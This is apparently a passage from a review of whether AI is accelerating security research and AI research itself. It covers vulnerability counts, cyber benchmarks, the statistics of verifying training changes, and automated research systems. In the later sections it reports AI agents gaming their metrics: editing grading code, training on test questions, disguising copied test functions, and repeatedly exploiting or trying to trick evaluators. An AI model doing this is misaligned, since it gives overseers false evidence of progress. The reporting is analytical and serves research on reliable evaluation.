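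The table shows a clear change in security. It gives the number of vulnerabilities that four software makers disclosed and how many of those were credited to AI in the records.

| Software | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Credited to AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 15 |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 18, and perhaps 9 more |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 37 |
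| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 26 |

The number of serious vulnerabilities also rose. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 1,550 of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The practical change may be smaller, because the security company VulnCheck found that published vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026, while those known to have been used in attacks grew by 10%. However, attacks can follow disclosure by months or years.

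Cunningham and Rush think an acceleration in mathematics is likely but hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but the increase is weak evidence of their quality. AI also contributed to solving three problems, or parts of problems, from well-known lists that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. These solutions are better evidence of acceleration because nobody can add easy questions to the lists afterwards, but three cases are too few to establish a rate.

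They tracked seven measures of algorithmic efficiency and found no clear change in any. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year from better software since 2013 and is still improving at about that pace. The record for compressing a fixed sample of Wikipedia has not moved since October 2023. Some of the seven measures were unlikely to show an effect yet. The figures for Gurobi, a commercial program for solving planning problems, end with its 2025 release, and progress in reducing the theoretical number of operations needed to multiply large matrices has been very slow for decades.

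Only two of the seven measure how efficiently people can train a neural network. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on fixed hardware. The time needed fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and the five improvements credited to AI account for a fairly small share of that reduction. In the other contest, entrants train a program to classify images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection, with 94% accuracy. An automated system from the company Hiverge cut the 2.59-second record by about 23%, a good but not unusual result for that contest.

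#### Why security moved first

Cunningham and Rush offer four possible explanations: people have spent more on AI searches in security, some fields are harder for models, companies keep some discoveries secret, and some fields have better data. Higher spending is certainly part of the explanation, since Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, but it is unlikely to be all of it. Cunningham and Rush quote the AI researcher Jerry Tworek, who finds it reassuring that people have used so much AI on the nanoGPT contest with so little result.

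Years of competition explain the CIFAR-10 result better than slow testing does, since a complete training run there takes only about two seconds. Contestants have already removed most of the obvious waste, much as curl's developers had fixed most of the obvious flaws in their code before Mythos Preview analyzed it.

The comparison also undercounts algorithmic improvements, for a reason unrelated to AI. The security figures include every reported flaw, even minor ones in neglected programs, whereas the contests record only improvements on the best result so far. If an agent found fifty bugs in a badly written program, all of them would appear in a vulnerability database, but if it found fifty ways to speed up a company's badly written training code, none would appear in the contest records.

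Secrecy matters more for AI than for the other fields. A company that finds a cheaper way to train its models gains an advantage by keeping it secret, while someone who finds a vulnerability in another organisation's software usually has to report it before anyone can fix it. Outsiders may also have weaker tools. Anthropic says it has limited its Fable 5 model's effectiveness on requests about building frontier models, such as setting up the software for pretraining.

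Secrecy cannot explain everything, though. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported beating the best known results on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing. Cunningham and Rush would have expected such methods to speed up improvements to public records by August, and they call it a puzzle that this did not happen. The evidence suggests that skill at finding vulnerabilities does not carry over quickly to well-explored problems with public records, but it leaves open whether the skill carries over quickly to AI companies' private code.

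### Cyber ability has outpaced its own trend

If hacking ability were simply general ability applied to security, the two should rise together in AI models. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

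The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how long cyber tasks would take a human expert and finds the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this length doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend. On METR's broader set of software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4 months with it.

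Until February, cyber ability was growing no faster than general software ability, and if anything slightly more slowly. The divergence depends on two models released in the spring. One extra model can't shift a fitted trend very far, so the small change in METR's figure is weak evidence that Mythos Preview was ordinary at other software tasks. AISI's measurements also have a ceiling. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

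Epoch AI also found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of the four general metrics it studied, and attributed it to reasoning models, which first appeared in late 2024. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks Mythos may mark a further acceleration on tasks that agents carry out. He cautions that Mythos is a single data point and may reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain.

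A jump in hacking ability could mean that the skill is more specialised than Anthropic suggests. But modest general progress can also produce a jump when a task has many steps that must all succeed. If an attack takes ten steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time, it will finish the whole attack in about 11% of attempts (0.8<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.11). If its success rate on each step rises to 90%, it will finish in about 35% of attempts, more than three times as often.

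This matches exploit writing, the part of hacking where the improvement was clearest. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits as a step change, and they were most worried by its ability to combine several vulnerabilities into a complete attack. Epoch AI agrees about exploits but is unsure how much better the model is at finding vulnerabilities on a fixed budget, because spending on the search rose so sharply at the same time. It thinks the model's main advantages in finding vulnerabilities are that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which findings are serious.

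Writing an exploit starts from a known flaw and takes a long series of attempts, each with quick feedback. The nearest equivalent in AI research is the engineering that turns someone's idea into a working experiment, which agents already do fairly well. The argument that security skill carries over to AI design is about the earlier stage, noticing that something in the design could be better. There is much less evidence of a sudden improvement at that stage, even within security.

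## The cost of checking that a change is an improvement

A security agent can check a suspected memory error within seconds by running the program and seeing whether it crashes. Testing a new optimiser setting requires training models, and the evidence is usually a small difference between results that would have varied anyway. This is the strongest objection to expecting success with vulnerabilities to carry over to AI design. An agent may be just as good at proposing changes to a training recipe, but finding out which ones work takes far more time and compute.

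### What lets a search grow with spending

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (January 2026), the security researcher Sean Heelan calls a task "industrialised" when the main limit on it is how much model output someone can pay for. For this to happen, an agent must be able to search for solutions without human help, which takes suitable tools and enough ability to react sensibly to what it finds. It must also have a fast, accurate way to verify a solution without involving a person.

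An agent can search for memory errors and verify the ones it finds. It can also search for improvements to a training recipe, since it can edit the code and start experiments itself. Verifying those improvements is harder, because a training run is slow and a single run is often not accurate enough to show whether a change helped.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research similarly distinguishes software tasks that are easy and cheap to verify from those that are harder to check. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he explains that models do so well on easily verified tasks because they can write tests and then keep changing their program until it passes, so a bad decision does little lasting harm. He estimates that models can handle tasks of this kind about 20 times longer than those in METR's test suite, provided the tasks need no new ideas. He bases this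 figure mostly on his own experiments and a few demonstrations.

Greenblatt puts little of today's AI research in the easy category, because he thinks most of it needs expensive experiments or good judgement. Progress can also be limited when results are easy to check. He gave agents an easily verified AI research task, improving something already well optimised, and they made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a week. They spent most of their time on small adjustments and were poor at finding good ideas.

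### How many runs a comparison takes

Two runs of the same recipe end with slightly different losses, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained five times. The standard deviation was almost as large when only the starting parameters varied.

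Call this standard deviation σ and the true gain from a change δ. A rule of thumb from medical statistics, which Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared Over D-squared*, suggested memorising, gives the number of runs needed for each recipe:

*n* ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

With that many runs, a researcher has an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of δ and a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists. The rule follows from the standard error of the difference between two averages, which is σ√(2/*n*). For those error rates, δ must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% power). Solving for *n* gives 15.7(σ/δ)², and Lehr rounded the 15.7 up to 16. A gain half the size of the noise therefore needs about 63 runs of each recipe, and a gain half that size needs four times as many.

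DeepMind's fitted equation for the loss predicts that a change that saves 5% of the compute lowers the loss of a 300-million-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens by about 0.009. With noise of 0.008, a researcher would need about 13 runs of each recipe to detect it. A 1% saving lowers the loss by 0.002 and would take about 300 runs of each. These figures are rough because the noise estimate comes from models trained on much less text.

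A large company has enough compute for such a test. Training 63 models of that size on each of two recipes takes about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or 0.24% of the compute DeepMind used for Gopher. Testing 700 changes equally carefully, with one shared set of runs for the old recipe, would take more than 80% of Gopher's compute.

Researchers often run each recipe only once. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) used single runs for most of its comparisons because one set of experiments on 3-billion-parameter models already used about 1.07 trillion tokens. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different random seeds. The repeats showed that the project had been reporting differences smaller than the noise between runs.

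Benchmark scores can be noisier than the loss. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that the accuracy of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly across eight seeds, even with the data in the same order. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces this noise. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), the average over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points across three runs, although those runs shared the first 90% of their training and so probably understate the noise. Occasionally, a run also goes wrong altogether. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty pretraining runs at five model sizes and found mostly consistent training with a few outliers. An outlier can hide a real gain or create a false one if nobody repeats the run.

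### False improvements add up

Suppose a program tests 700 changes that do nothing, and accepts any whose apparent gain would occur by chance only 5% of the time. It will accept about 35 of them. If the search also includes 100 real improvements and detects 80, about 30% of the accepted changes are useless. A threshold strict enough to make one false acceptance unlikely across all 700 tests would roughly triple the number of runs each test needs.

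Retesting only the accepted changes takes less compute. If the program repeats the test on all 115 with new seeds, only about two useless changes should remain, along with 64 of the real improvements. Some automated systems use a lighter version of this. The system in *AutoScientists* (2026) accepts a change at once if it beats the current best score by more than twice the noise, and reruns smaller gains with a second seed. Both runs must then beat the current best. This rule is lenient at the start of a search. If the new recipe is exactly as good as the old one, both of its runs will beat the old recipe's single run a third of the time. The rule becomes stricter later, because a best score that many changes have failed to beat is usually partly due to luck.

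*PACE* (2026) tested agents that modify themselves and keep any change that raises a noisy score. They kept 13 to 21 changes per run. When the researchers rechecked these changes without the randomness, 72% to 100% were not real improvements. The weakest agent lost about five percentage points of accuracy on new questions, while the strongest had no net loss. Agents that used statistical tests accepted fewer than one change per run, so they avoided the false gains but hardly changed.

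Reusing the same test data is also a problem, because later proposals depend on earlier results and can come to fit those particular examples. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model spend 200 rounds proposing changes to a program that classifies forest cover. With existing methods, up to 20.7% of the accepted changes were false improvements. Their own method accepted no false improvements. It tells the model only whether a change passed, and accounts for every sequence of decisions that could have led to the current test.

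That protection makes small gains harder to detect. With eight proposals a round, there are more than two trillion ways to have accepted five changes by round 100. The evidence required grows only with the logarithm of that number, so by Sun and colleagues' formula the smallest detectable gain in round 100 is about 2.6 times what it was in round one. The final program was within 0.04 percentage points of the best alternative, which also suggests that the false changes did little harm in this experiment.

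### Gains that shrink in larger models

Repeating a small experiment makes its result more precise, but the change being tested may still fail at full size. New optimisers are the best-studied example. Their inventors often claim that these optimisers train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues found in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) that many of these claims came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Tuning only the learning rate in a common AdamW baseline recipe made training up to twice as fast for a 100-million-parameter model.

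After careful tuning, the advantage of the best new optimisers was 1.4x for models with 0.1 billion parameters and only 1.1x for models with 1.2 billion. The ranking also depended on the amount of training text. Muon was best at around the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but two other optimisers overtook it at eight times that amount. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) therefore recommends testing on a grid of model sizes and tokens per parameter. With four values of each, comparing two recipes takes 32 runs, not counting repeats.

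Tests on small models can mislead because something that limits those models matters less in large ones, or because another component interferes with the change as the model grows. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case of the second kind. Starting training with smaller parameters lowered the loss by about 0.05 in a 0.1-billion-parameter model but by only 0.003 in a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Part of the cause was a small constant in a step that rescales the network's internal values. When those values became small enough, the constant outweighed them and masked the effect of the change. The gain returned after the researchers removed this obstacle and another in the attention mechanism. A search that dropped the idea after the larger test would have discarded a real improvement.

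Some gains persist in larger models. *OmniOpt* (2026) reports that two modifications to Muon helped standard Transformers at both 350 million and 1 billion parameters, although their benefits were no longer additive in a different architecture. Together they lowered loss by only about 0.005 at the smaller size. If the noise was similar to that in the 300-million-parameter experiment, confirming a difference that small would take about 36 runs of each recipe.

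Scaling-law fits reduce the risk of choosing a change that works only in small models. After the usual comparison at several sizes, a researcher fits a curve to each recipe's results, such as

*L* = *E* + *A*/*C*<sup>α</sup>

where *L* is the loss, *C* the compute, and *E*, *A* and α are constants estimated from the runs. The gap between the curves at the planned budget is the predicted gain. Because every run helps to determine the whole curve, the researcher needs fewer repeats at each size, and a shrinking gap is visible before the expensive run begins.

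The prediction still depends on how the optimisers' advantage shrinks as models grow. If it falls by the same amount with every tenfold increase in model size, the results from Wen and colleagues imply that it disappears at around 3 billion parameters. If it falls by the same proportion, an advantage of about 1.03x remains at 12 billion. Their experiments stopped at 1.2 billion, so they don't show which is right. A close fit to the data wouldn't settle it either, because Kaplan's rule for model size was wrong even though it fitted its data almost perfectly.

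### When the search exploits the metric

More runs and larger models don't help if the metric is faulty. For example, splitting text into shorter tokens usually lowers the average loss per token, because each token is easier to predict, even if the model has learned nothing more. A person might never try this to improve the score, but an automated search is likely to find it, because it tries thousands of changes and keeps those that score best, whether or not they improve the model.

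Agents also exploit metrics in more obvious ways. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) warns that research loops with a single score tend to raise it by changing the random seed or narrowing the test data. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues asked agents to raise small models' benchmark scores through post-training. In early trials one agent edited the grading code, and another submitted a model that its original developer had already fine-tuned.

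The researchers then banned such tricks and had a language model check for them, but several agents still trained on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest average score, was also flagged for violations most often, in 12 of its 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions copied from the test, apparently to disguise them. Greater ability does not always lead to more cheating, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest average score and no violations.

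Fuzzing has a useful safeguard against this. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fuzzer favours inputs that reach new parts of the program, but reports a bug only when a separate detector finds an error. Many automated research systems use the same score to guide the search and to judge its results. The paper recommends a final test hidden from the search, which a laboratory could set up by keeping some evaluation data and training runs where the agents cannot access them. This takes more resources than a crash detector, and the laboratory has to replace the data if too many results leak back into the search.

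### Exact checks and better predictions

The objection is much weaker for changes that aren't supposed to alter the model. Faster low-level code, such as FlashAttention, can be checked against the old version's output in minutes. This meets both of Heelan's conditions, and Greenblatt likewise counts writing faster versions of precisely specified experiments as easy to verify. He excludes many optimisations of full-scale runs because testing them is expensive and some, such as synchronising chips less closely, do alter the result.

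Noise also does not prevent researchers from finding large gains. A reduction of 0.05 in loss is six times the noise in the 300-million-parameter experiment, so one run of each recipe would usually be enough to detect it. The large amount of compute needed for checking mainly makes it harder to find small flaws and those that appear only at large scale.

Better models might also need fewer runs because they can predict the results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) asked language models to forecast the rest of real training runs from their settings, code and first fifth. In ten groups of pretraining runs, GPT-5.6 Sol picked one run from each group to continue. The gap in final loss between its pick and the best run averaged no more than 1% of the group's range. Matching that result by continuing the runs that were ahead at that point would have taken a quarter or half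 of the runs, so the forecasts saved 33.5% of the training budget in one collection of runs and 42.6% in the other.

Two models also predicted the effect of a code change before it took effect, and correctly ordered all 36 pairs of runs that differed by it. This is limited evidence of forecasting skill, because every pair involved the same change, which froze part of the network from step 150 onwards and raised the final loss by 0.116, many times the usual noise. Forecasts did not improve the choice of runs in fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and no method reliably spotted failing runs in advance. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol similar past runs cut its forecasting error by 39%, which suggests that a company with years of private records could do better.

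Predicting which changes will help may get harder just as it becomes more valuable. Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, studied public logs of automated research in which a model judged proposed changes before running them. The share of changes that helped fell from 70% in the first two rounds to 43% from the sixth round on. As successful changes accumulated, the accuracy of the model's confident judgements fell from 82.8% to 56.9%, not far above chance. Ji and Ding got better final results from the same number of training runs by having the model compare several ideas first and consult similar past attempts. Prediction can therefore make better use of a limited number of training runs, but a laboratory still has to train models to find out which predictions were right.

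### Which flaws are cheap to check

Checking a fix takes far more resources for some of the four kinds of flaw in architectures and training recipes than for others. The table lists the four kinds in order, starting with the one that needs the fewest.

| Kind of flaw | How to check a fix | Typical cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding error | Compare the output with a known correct result | Seconds to minutes | Nobody has stated the correct result |
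| Wasted computation | Compare outputs with the old code and time both | Minutes, or a large run if the waste appears only at full scale | The faster code subtly changes training |
| Mistaken design choice | Train both recipes repeatedly at several sizes | Dozens to hundreds of small runs | The gain is noise or disappears in larger models |
| Missing idea | Build and tune the new design, then compare it at several sizes | The same runs, plus the cost of tuning | A good design loses to an older one with years of tuning |

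The two largest known gains in pretraining efficiency, the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule, belong in the bottom two rows of the table. An agent limited to checks that need little compute would have found neither. It could still help a laboratory make such discoveries by speeding up its code, which would let the laboratory train more models on the same chips.

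## What automated searches over AI designs have found

Since 2025, researchers have used AI agents to search for improvements to training code, training recipes, architectures and the agents' own scaffolding. The agents have found flaws, including an expert's mistakes in his own recipe. Most of the gains come from faster code or better settings for small models, and few have had a measured effect on the training of a leading model.

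### One search, step by step

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released *autoresearch* in March 2026. The program lets a coding agent improve the training recipe of nanochat, Karpathy's small open-source language model. A person gives the agent written instructions, a training script and a metric. The agent then repeats a short cycle, which *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* describes:

1. The agent reviews the earlier results and chooses a change to try, such as stronger weight decay.
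2. It edits the script and trains a small model for five minutes.
3. The script measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen, in bits per byte.
4. If the result beats the best so far, the agent saves the new script, which becomes the baseline for the next change. Otherwise it restores the old one.

A single chip can complete about 12 of these cycles an hour. Because the metric counts bits per byte of text instead of per token, the agent can't improve its score just by splitting text into shorter tokens. The five-minute limit is a bigger problem, because a change that helps a model learn quickly at first may not help in a longer run. In DeepMind's comparison, for example, Adam was ahead of AdamW for most of training before falling behind.

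Fortune (2026) reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and it tried 700 changes and found 20 improvements. He then applied all 20 to a model with 24 layers instead of 12. The training time this model needed to match OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

That is a compute multiplier of about 1.12, or five to six weeks of progress at the often-cited rate of 3x a year. If the 20 changes contributed equally, each improved efficiency by about 0.6%. Gains that small are hard to tell from noise, and autoresearch accepts a change after a single better result. The test on the larger model is therefore stronger evidence than the number of accepted changes, but it measured only their combined effect, so a few of the 20 may do nothing.

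Two of the changes corrected mistakes, according to The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026). One was a missing multiplier in the attention mechanism. A Transformer compares lists of numbers that represent tokens to determine how much information to take from each earlier token. Nanochat first rescales these lists to a standard magnitude, which keeps the comparison scores within a narrow range. Without a multiplier to widen that range, the model spreads its attention too evenly. The other mistake was applying no regularisation, such as weight decay, to the value embeddings, an extra table of numbers that gives the attention layers information about each token.

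Neither mistake stopped the model from learning, so Karpathy had no obvious sign of a problem, and he had considered nanochat "already a fairly manually well-tuned project". This is good evidence that agents can find mistakes in training recipes that experts have overlooked. But nanochat is a small project with one main developer, and its mistakes were months old rather than decades old. A recipe that a large team at a company has tuned for years probably has fewer mistakes.

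The search also did not lead to recursive self-improvement. Nanochat is far too weak to do research, and the agent that improved it was no better at finding improvements afterwards.

Other runs had higher success rates. Garry's List describes one on eight chips that had kept 29 of 276 changes, or about one in ten, compared with one in 35 in the two-day search. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used a variant of autoresearch to speed up Liquid, the company's software for web page templates. Willison reports that about 120 experiments produced 93 saved changes, one of which cut the time to read a template by about 12%. Ordinary software is an easier target because checking a change doesn't require training a model.

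### Searches for faster code

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, works on a population of programs instead of a single best version. A person describes the problem and supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores each attempt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that a language model then alters some of the better programs, in a loop modelled on natural selection. The system compiles and scores the new programs, and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) notes that only correct programs with high scores go back into the population.

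AlphaEvolve is also designed to keep a variety of programs. For example, it can evolve separate populations, or keep the best program of each length even when a program of another length scores higher. This helps when an improvement takes two changes and the first lowers the score on its own. Autoresearch would undo the first change and might never try the second.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists AlphaEvolve's targets as data-centre scheduling, circuit design, compiler output and the code for multiplying matrices. The result most relevant to training is a 23% speedup of a *kernel*, a small program that carries out one of a model's basic operations on a particular chip. This shortened Gemini's training by 1%. Google reported the saving for Gemini itself, so it does not depend on extrapolating from small models.

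AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so its search shortened training for the models that power it. But if training efficiency improves 3x a year, a 1% saving in training time equals only about three days of progress. Training a Gemini model slightly faster also doesn't make it better at finding the next kernel.

Automated searches can still require considerable human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematical research spent many months adjusting the goals they gave it, because they often discovered what a valid solution required only after seeing the system's early attempts. Searches for faster kernels probably need less of this adjustment, since a faster program with the same output is clearly better.

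Other developers have since released open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. A 2026 project on homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, applied AlphaEvolve to code for Google's TPU chips. The search is easy to reuse because people need to change only the instructions, starting code and evaluator.

#### Anthropic's training-code test

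Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible. The revised code must pass the same correctness checks as the original. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, while Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

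Anthropic warns that the 52x result does not represent a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. A 52x speedup means about 98% of the original running time was avoidable. A company's main training code can't be that wasteful if it already uses its chips reasonably efficiently. For example, if a large run reaches 40% of its chips' maximum arithmetic speed, perfect code could make it at most 2.5 times as fast without changing the calculation.

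The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started with the same code. The average speedup grew about 17-fold in less than a year, a large improvement in a skill that a self-improving system would need. This is not evidence that AI self-improvement has become self-sustaining, because Anthropic's staff and growing supply of compute also contributed to the newer model, and the test does not measure how much of the improvement came from earlier models' work.

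#### Moving Claude to AMD chips

Anthropic told investors in a November 2026 presentation that Mythos Preview got Claude running on AMD's MI355X chips in about three days, with "basically no human intervention", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, so moving a model to another company's hardware requires new kernels. Mythos Preview wrote or adapted nearly all of them. Anthropic estimates that such a move used to take dozens of engineers six to 12 months.

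Those numbers imply a speedup of 60x to 120x, but they may not describe the same amount of work. According to a footnote in the presentation, the three days covered only one model's prompt processing "at a useful level of performance". Prompt processing is the stage in which a model reads its input before it starts to reply. Anthropic has not said whether the work included generating the reply, or how fast the model ran compared with the same model on Nvidia chips. The six to 12 months is an estimate based on earlier projects, not a measurement of people doing the same job.

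Other evidence suggests that AI has become much better at writing kernels. In August 2025, AMD tested its own agent on 30 kernels that experts had already written. The agent got 19 right, and on average these ran at 0.92 times the speed of the experts' versions. Less than a year later, an AMD executive said that some AI-written kernels were better than the best hand-tuned ones, although AMD benefits if customers believe leaving Nvidia is easy.

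The AMD work gave Anthropic access to more chips rather than correcting a flaw in Claude's training recipe. The company has an agreement with AMD for up to two gigawatts of chips. The port raises the physical part of effective compute, and it can help with later research if Anthropic uses some of those chips for experiments. However, the agents need chips to test their kernels on, and Tom's Hardware reports that, according to the research company SemiAnalysis, a shortage of chips for this purpose has held AMD back.

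### A search for new architectures

ASI-Arch, a system from 2025, tried to find new designs instead of tuning an existing one. It looked for versions of *linear attention*, a family of methods whose cost grows in proportion to the length of a text instead of with its square. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes three obstacles to automating this work:

- Language models have limited built-in knowledge of architecture design, because there is relatively little published work on it.
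- Adding a new layer means changing a large codebase, where a single error can silently spoil the training.
- The only way to measure a design is to pretrain a model and run benchmarks, which is expensive and gives the agents a score to exploit.

The second obstacle can make results look very good. If a faulty attention layer lets the model see the token it is supposed to predict, the loss will fall sharply even though the model has learned nothing useful.

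ASI-Arch divides the work among three agents and a shared memory. The Researcher reads summaries of past experiments and relevant human knowledge, then explains its idea and writes the code in a single step. If a proposal fails the preliminary checks, the Researcher gets specific feedback and revises it. The Engineer trains and tests the model, the Analyzer interprets the result, and the memory stores it for later rounds. The system first explores many designs, then tests the promising ones more thoroughly.

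The system ran 1,773 experiments using about 20,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for an hour) and produced 106 architectures that its developers described as state of the art. They originally titled their paper *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, after the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

Comparing ASI-Arch to AlphaGo was too generous. The rules of Go determine who has won, but an architecture's value depends on how it performs at the size and training budget developers want. ASI-Arch used an average of about 11 GPU-hours per experiment, so most of its models must have been small. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with model size, which suggests that small tests can make a design look much better or worse than it would prove at larger sizes.

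The figure of 106 is also too high a measure of how much the system discovered, because many architectures can beat the same older design by using variations on one idea, and some will do so by luck when a search tries more than a thousand. A single design that kept its advantage in large models trained by other teams would be a stronger result. ASI-Arch did show that agents can take architectural ideas from proposal to trained model, which is an achievement given the three obstacles.

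ASI-Arch's later proposals also drew on the stored results of its earlier experiments. But the model that generated the proposals stayed the same, because it was not replaced with one built on the architectures the search found.

### Agents that rewrite agents

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) comes closer to recursive self-improvement because its agent edits its own code. It uses tests on programming tasks in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine required.

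The system starts with one coding agent and builds an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks some agents from the archive, and each writes a modified version of itself. New agents that still work join the archive, and the system discards the rest. An agent that scores poorly can stay in the archive and later have a successful descendant. The agent's score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%.

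The language model inside the agent did not change. The improvements were in the scaffolding, such as the tools for viewing and editing files, so they corrected flaws in the agent's design rather than in the model's training.

Rewriting an agent is a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at rewriting itself. But a higher benchmark score is only indirect evidence that it has. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that addresses this problem by choosing agents according to how well their whole line of descendants performs. That measure is closer to what recursive self-improvement requires, because an agent with mediocre scores may still produce better descendants than the top-scoring agent.

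Another limit is that the Darwin Gödel Machine can't change how it chooses parents or manages the archive. People designed this search procedure, and it stays fixed as the agent improves. *MetaSkill-Evolve* (2026) makes the same criticism of self-improving agents in general, which usually rewrite the instructions for their tasks but not the procedure that produces the rewrites. The paper proposes improving both, on two timescales. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit their own improvement procedures, and says they have made gains in more than one field.

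An editable procedure can make recursion stronger, but only if the new procedure finds improvements faster than the old one did. Measuring this takes a longer experiment. If each rewrite takes a day to evaluate, a researcher needs weeks of results to tell whether later rewrites bring larger gains than earlier ones.

#### AIDE²

In July 2026, the company Weco AI published what it called the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. The inner loop of its system, AIDE², is an agent that does automated research, and the outer loop rewrites that agent. AI Agent Store's *Weekly signal* (2026) says the outer loop took about 100 steps over eight days. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026) says the inner agent went through seven versions and ended up better than one that Weco's experts had tuned by hand for two years.

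The agent improved at research, which is more relevant to recursive self-improvement than a gain in ordinary coding, but Weco classes the result as only "Level-1" recursive self-improvement. A more demanding test would put the improved agent in charge of the outer loop for another eight days and compare the results with those from the first eight. Larger improvements, or improvements found sooner, would be good evidence that the system had become better at improving itself.

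The comparison with human work measures elapsed time rather than effort, with eight days being about a ninetieth of two years. The experts probably did not work on the agent continuously, while the outer loop could run experiments day and night. Weco also develops such agents commercially, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (2026) reports what may be the most interesting result: the rate at which the inner agent exploited flaws in its scoring fell from 63% to 34%, though that is still high for a system meant to run without supervision. The outer loop scored each version on a metric that the inner agent could not see. Cheating on the visible score does not improve the hidden one, so the outer loop would tend to favor versions that cheated less.

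A company called Recursive had a similar problem with its automated research system. Clauday's *Loop Daily* (2026) says the system kept trying to trick its evaluator, so strengthening the evaluator became part of the research. The company reported the best results on three benchmarks, including one that people had been optimising for two years. In an announcement published by Amazon (2026), its chief executive, Richard Socher, claims that the system can "outperform years of human optimization" and that its advantage will compound as its research loops run. The benchmark results support the first claim for those tasks, but the second depends on whether the improvements make the research system itself better, which the results don't show.

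### Research without a score

All of these agents worked towards a score that people had defined. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a score in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, which reports the experiment Salvaggio cites. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

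The agents did all the engineering but made little progress on the questions. The original authors graded the results and rejected both papers the agents produced. The main test used Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, so the failure was probably not specific to one model.

The design has two advantages over most tests of AI research. The agents could not have memorised the papers, which were unpublished, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. However, the graders may prefer answers that resemble their own, and two papers are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. Kirgis and colleagues describe their results as early evidence.

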